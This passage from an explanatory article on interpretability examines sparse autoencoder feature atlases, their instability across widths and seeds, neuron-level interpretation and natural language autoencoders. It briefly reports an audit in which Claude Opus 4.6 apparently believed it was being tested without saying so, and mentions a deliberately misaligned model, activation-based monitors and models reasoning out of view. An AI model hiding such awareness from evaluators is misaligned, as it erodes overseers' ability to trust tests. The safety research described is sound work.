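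Their other main example is Anthropic's work on how Claude writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. Changing the latents confirmed that the model was planning ahead. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but would first have had to guess that the word was worth looking for.

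This explanation of the mixed results is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against SAEs as detectors. Neither example used a released suite. The headline study trained its own SAE, and its findings are about headlines rather than a language model's computations. Anthropic studied a closed model. The headline study also compared its SAE with language models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might produce better hypotheses.

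Simple methods can lead to discoveries too. While testing their probes, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Many of the labels were wrong. In a check of 1,000 sentences, the combined answers of three language models differed from the labels 25% of the time. But logistic regression on the raw activations picked out many of the same errors. In another dataset, a punctuation latent led the researchers to notice that AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often than human ones. They could also see this without an SAE, by running their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the highest-scoring tokens.

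The latents still had practical advantages. Their feature pages already existed, and several latents can point to separate problems, whereas a probe combines everything into one score. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question-mark problem from linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves.

Discovery also depends on what the dictionary contains. Testing a hypothesis can show that a latent's label was wrong, but it can't reveal a concept that has no latent. If a dictionary has no good latent for harmful intent, a researcher who browses it for dangerous behaviour may miss it. Researchers could test discovery directly by planting a known flaw in a dataset or model, giving one group a feature atlas and another group probes and a current language model, and seeing which group finds the flaw first.

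## Are dictionary features the right units to catalogue?

The entries in a feature atlas depend on the width of the dictionary, and many of them change even when only the random seed does. If the entries were parts of the model that someone had found and written down, separately trained dictionaries for the same model would have mostly the same entries.

### Feature splitting

In a wider dictionary, one general latent often becomes several specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. A wider dictionary had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

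At a few layers, Gemma Scope has dictionaries of many widths, from 16K latents to about a million, so a user can follow a concept from one width to the next. At a fixed L0, the average latent fires less often in a wider dictionary. With an L0 of 78, it fires on one token in 210 in the narrowest dictionary and on one in 13,400 in the widest. One latent for dogs might therefore become separate latents for puppies, breeds and dog shows.

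Wider dictionaries may also represent things that narrower ones miss. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues took a latent about historical events that harmed many people and collected the latents most similar to it from three dictionaries for the same layer. The 36 latents they collected formed groups such as wars, pandemics and financial crises. One was the Brexit latent mentioned earlier, which had no close match in the narrower dictionaries. He and colleagues concluded from this that the wider dictionary had learned something new. This is weak evidence, though, because the narrower dictionaries could still represent Brexit by activating several latents together, such as ones for Britain, the European Union and referendums.

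### Is there a canonical set?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Researchers tested whether a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 768 latents was complete by adding latents to it, one at a time, from a dictionary with 1,536. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent supplies information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The error mostly fell for latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the narrow dictionary. In the wider dictionary, 657 latents (43%) had no close match in the narrow one. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest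 counterparts have a similarity of about 0.3. The researchers found new latents each time they doubled the dictionary size again, up to 12,288.

A different problem with wider dictionaries is that their latents can represent combinations instead of basic units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, activates two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, although "blue square" is not a basic unit.

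To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

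However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein as well as the general parts. The experiments also covered only two fairly small models. They still show a problem with looking for one correct width, since the narrow dictionaries were incomplete and many latents in the wide one were partly combinations.

### Changing only the seed

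Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of equal width (32,768 latents) on one MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and varied only the random initial weights.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries with 131K latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the proportion of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents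 in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents without a counterpart had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label has a detection score of 0.87. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary has a similarity of 0.10 and seems unrelated. An atlas based on one training run will therefore lack pages for some concepts that another run would have found.

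Gemma Scope can't show how much the random seed affects its dictionaries, because Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for all of them. Latents in neighbouring layers may therefore be similar partly because they started from the same random weights. Llama Scope reports that its TopK and ReLU dictionaries have similar latents, but it compares their similarity with that of random dictionaries, which is a weak baseline.

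### Stable and unstable latents

A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), suggests that the shared latents account for most of a dictionary's performance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

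The average was about 75%, which is also the expected overlap between any two of the dictionaries. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these dictionaries were narrower, were trained on the residual stream of a different model, and their features had to match only in decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose had found less overlap in wider dictionaries.

Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. In the table, "stable" latents reappear in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

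| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU was the most stable design across seeds but had the worst reconstruction. The large suites use JumpReLU or TopK, so seed dependence is probably more of a problem for them than for the earliest dictionaries. As training continued, the share of unstable TopK features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

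Unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fire less often than stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, but reconstruction error and prediction loss still rose much less. The labels also differed enough for GPT-5 to tell the two groups apart from labels alone with 88% accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Atlas users therefore have some reason to be more careful with labels about word fragments, punctuation or capital letters.

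The directions of individual unstable latents seldom reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The directions for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

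Real models may have many such regions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes evidence that days of the week and months of the year lie on loops, and that years in history lie on smooth curves. A loop has no natural starting point, so two dictionaries can divide it in different places and describe it equally well.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even a fixed dictionary can allow more than one decomposition of the same activation. Suppose that four latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the activation is (3, 1). The first two latents reconstruct it perfectly with strengths of 3 and 1, and the last two with strengths of 2 and 1. Both decompositions use two latents, so we can't tell from reconstruction or sparsity which pair the model "really" uses.

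Stability could still be a useful addition to feature pages. On a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could score well even though very few latents were stable, so measuring stability exposed a problem that label scores missed. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. But someone has to train several dictionaries first, which would take a lot of compute for a suite the size of Gemma Scope 2.

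### One dictionary for several models

Other researchers have tried to make the entries consistent across language models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent has the same index in all four.

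The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first match stretches of tokens that cover the same text. Each encoder then gives every latent a value. The software scales these values so that no model dominates, adds them up and keeps the latents with the highest totals. In half the training steps, it selects latents using only the values from one randomly chosen model, so that users can later run the dictionary on a single model. The loss also requires each model's latents to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

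When one model selected the latents, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, slightly less than the 83.1% for separate dictionaries. One shared set of labels also worked about as well as separate sets, at least among labels that passed an initial check for clarity. Ognev and colleagues could then add a new model by training only its encoder, decoder and biases, while keeping the existing latents and their labels.

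*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result. It translates the activations of several models into a common space, then trains one SAE there with 32 active latents. For any two models reading the same text, the number of latents active in both was about 60% of the number active in either, or about 24 shared latents out of 32. The figure was the same for an OLMo model left out of the SAE's training. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead gives each model some private latents alongside the shared ones, which leaves room for concepts that only one model has.

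These results make reusing an atlas more practical, but they are weaker evidence that its entries are natural units. SharedSAE's loss rewards agreement between models, so some agreement is inevitable. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested. Training with another seed might produce a different shared dictionary that works just as well.

### Does a useful description have to be unique?

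Paulo and Belrose think of SAEs as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations. Similarly, people can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and lightness. Both descriptions are accurate, and the better choice depends on the task. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try several SAE widths and use the one that suits their task.

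This is a good defence of many of the studies described earlier. To explain why Gemma answers "Austin", a researcher needs latents that fit the computation and pass an intervention test. It doesn't matter much if another dictionary would have split the concept of Texas into different latents.

The defence doesn't work for claims about everything in a model. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that it will never lie. A dictionary that omits interpretable latents found by another run can't support such a check. Comparisons between models are also risky if each has a separately trained dictionary, since a latent may be missing from one dictionary only because of its random seed. Google's method of fine-tuning the base model's dictionary for the chat model reduces this problem.

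### Neurons as catalogue entries

A model's own neurons don't depend on an SAE's width or seed, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers turned away from them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata had helped establish the view in a 2020 paper on image models and in OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons.

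The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata later clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

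Long quotations from the essay on the blog thezvi describe the method. Cammarata looks for one idea that covers all of a neuron's examples, and tries to describe it without listing groups of nouns. Modern language models help with examples that a person can't read. One neuron seemed to fire on "pr", base64 strings and Bengali text, but the decoded strings and translated Bengali also contained "pr" words. Cammarata explains many of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

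| Model | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpretable | OpenAI's project |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% have one main meaning | Random sample of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood | Preliminary audits of neuron "poles" |

Poles seem to be the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately. With 500 neurons, chance alone would usually move the GPT-2 XL estimate by no more than about four percentage points. The definition of a single meaning matters much more. OpenAI's project scored labels by how well they predicted activations, whereas Cammarata's count allows a neuron to have a main function and minor related ones. The 1.7% and 90% figures also come from two models of very different sizes and ages, and thezvi warns against reading the increase as a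 like-for-like improvement.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could have an entirely different role when it fires alongside one for socks.

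The dispute would be easier to settle if someone labelled both Qwen3-32B's neurons and an SAE's latents, then compared how well the labels predict activations, including weak ones, on new text. Neuronpedia already has a 65K-latent dictionary for layer 32 of that model. If the neuron labels did as well, the case for training large SAE suites would be much weaker, at least for MLPs. SAEs would still have a role in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

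Some catalogues already describe neurons by their effects. The website Neuron Personas catalogues a model's replies to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 MLP neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. These replies don't show that the neurons have anything to do with personas in ordinary use, because the neurons were forced to unusual values.

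### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without a fixed list of entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The first, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error, for example

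‖h − R(V(h))‖²

It uses reinforcement learning, which makes V more likely to write descriptions that let R rebuild the activation accurately.

An NLA can describe a whole situation because it expresses an activation in words, whereas an SAE has to express it through a few latents. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

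The objective doesn't reward true descriptions, however. V and R could develop a private code in which, say, "Paris" stands for any French text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. They measured how much information the descriptions contained, such as a user's implied occupation, and found that it increased during training in three Claude models. They compared their case-study findings with results from independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with NLAs did better than those without.

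These checks support the method in general, but a particular description could still contain an invented detail. Deleting the detail and running R again would be one test. If the reconstruction stays the same, the detail probably wasn't carrying information. If it gets worse, the detail was useful to R but may still be part of a private code.

The researchers released NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia now lists them in its main menu. NLAs could replace some uses of an atlas, especially working out what a model represents at one point in a conversation. They are less suited to measuring how often something happens. A latent always gives the same number for the same activation and takes little compute, whereas an NLA needs a language model to write each description. A researcher could use an NLA to discover a possible concept, then use a latent or a probe to look for it in millions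 of tokens.

Another alternative is the Jacobian lens, which uses an activation's average effect on later computation to find the words it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary work, with a demo for Qwen3.6 27B on Neuronpedia. The lens outputs tokens from the model's vocabulary, so its results don't need automated labels, but concepts that no single token expresses may be hard to see.

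### Changed priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The two companies that did most to establish feature atlases no longer treat a full decomposition of a model as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's team, explains the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI, with experiments to measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognised when it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

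Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the post and are also the first two names on Gemma Scope 2, which came out the same month, so the change didn't mean the team considered SAEs useless. But under the new approach, a suite has to help with a particular problem more than a simpler method would, and the negative probing results make that harder to argue. Google may not produce a full suite for every new Gemma model.

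Anthropic's change came a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate why models have behaved badly.

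According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation tools, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. An SAE atlas is more likely to help with the team's investigations than with routine monitoring, where probes usually do better. But the investigations usually concern a company's newest model, and the open atlases cover older or smaller ones.
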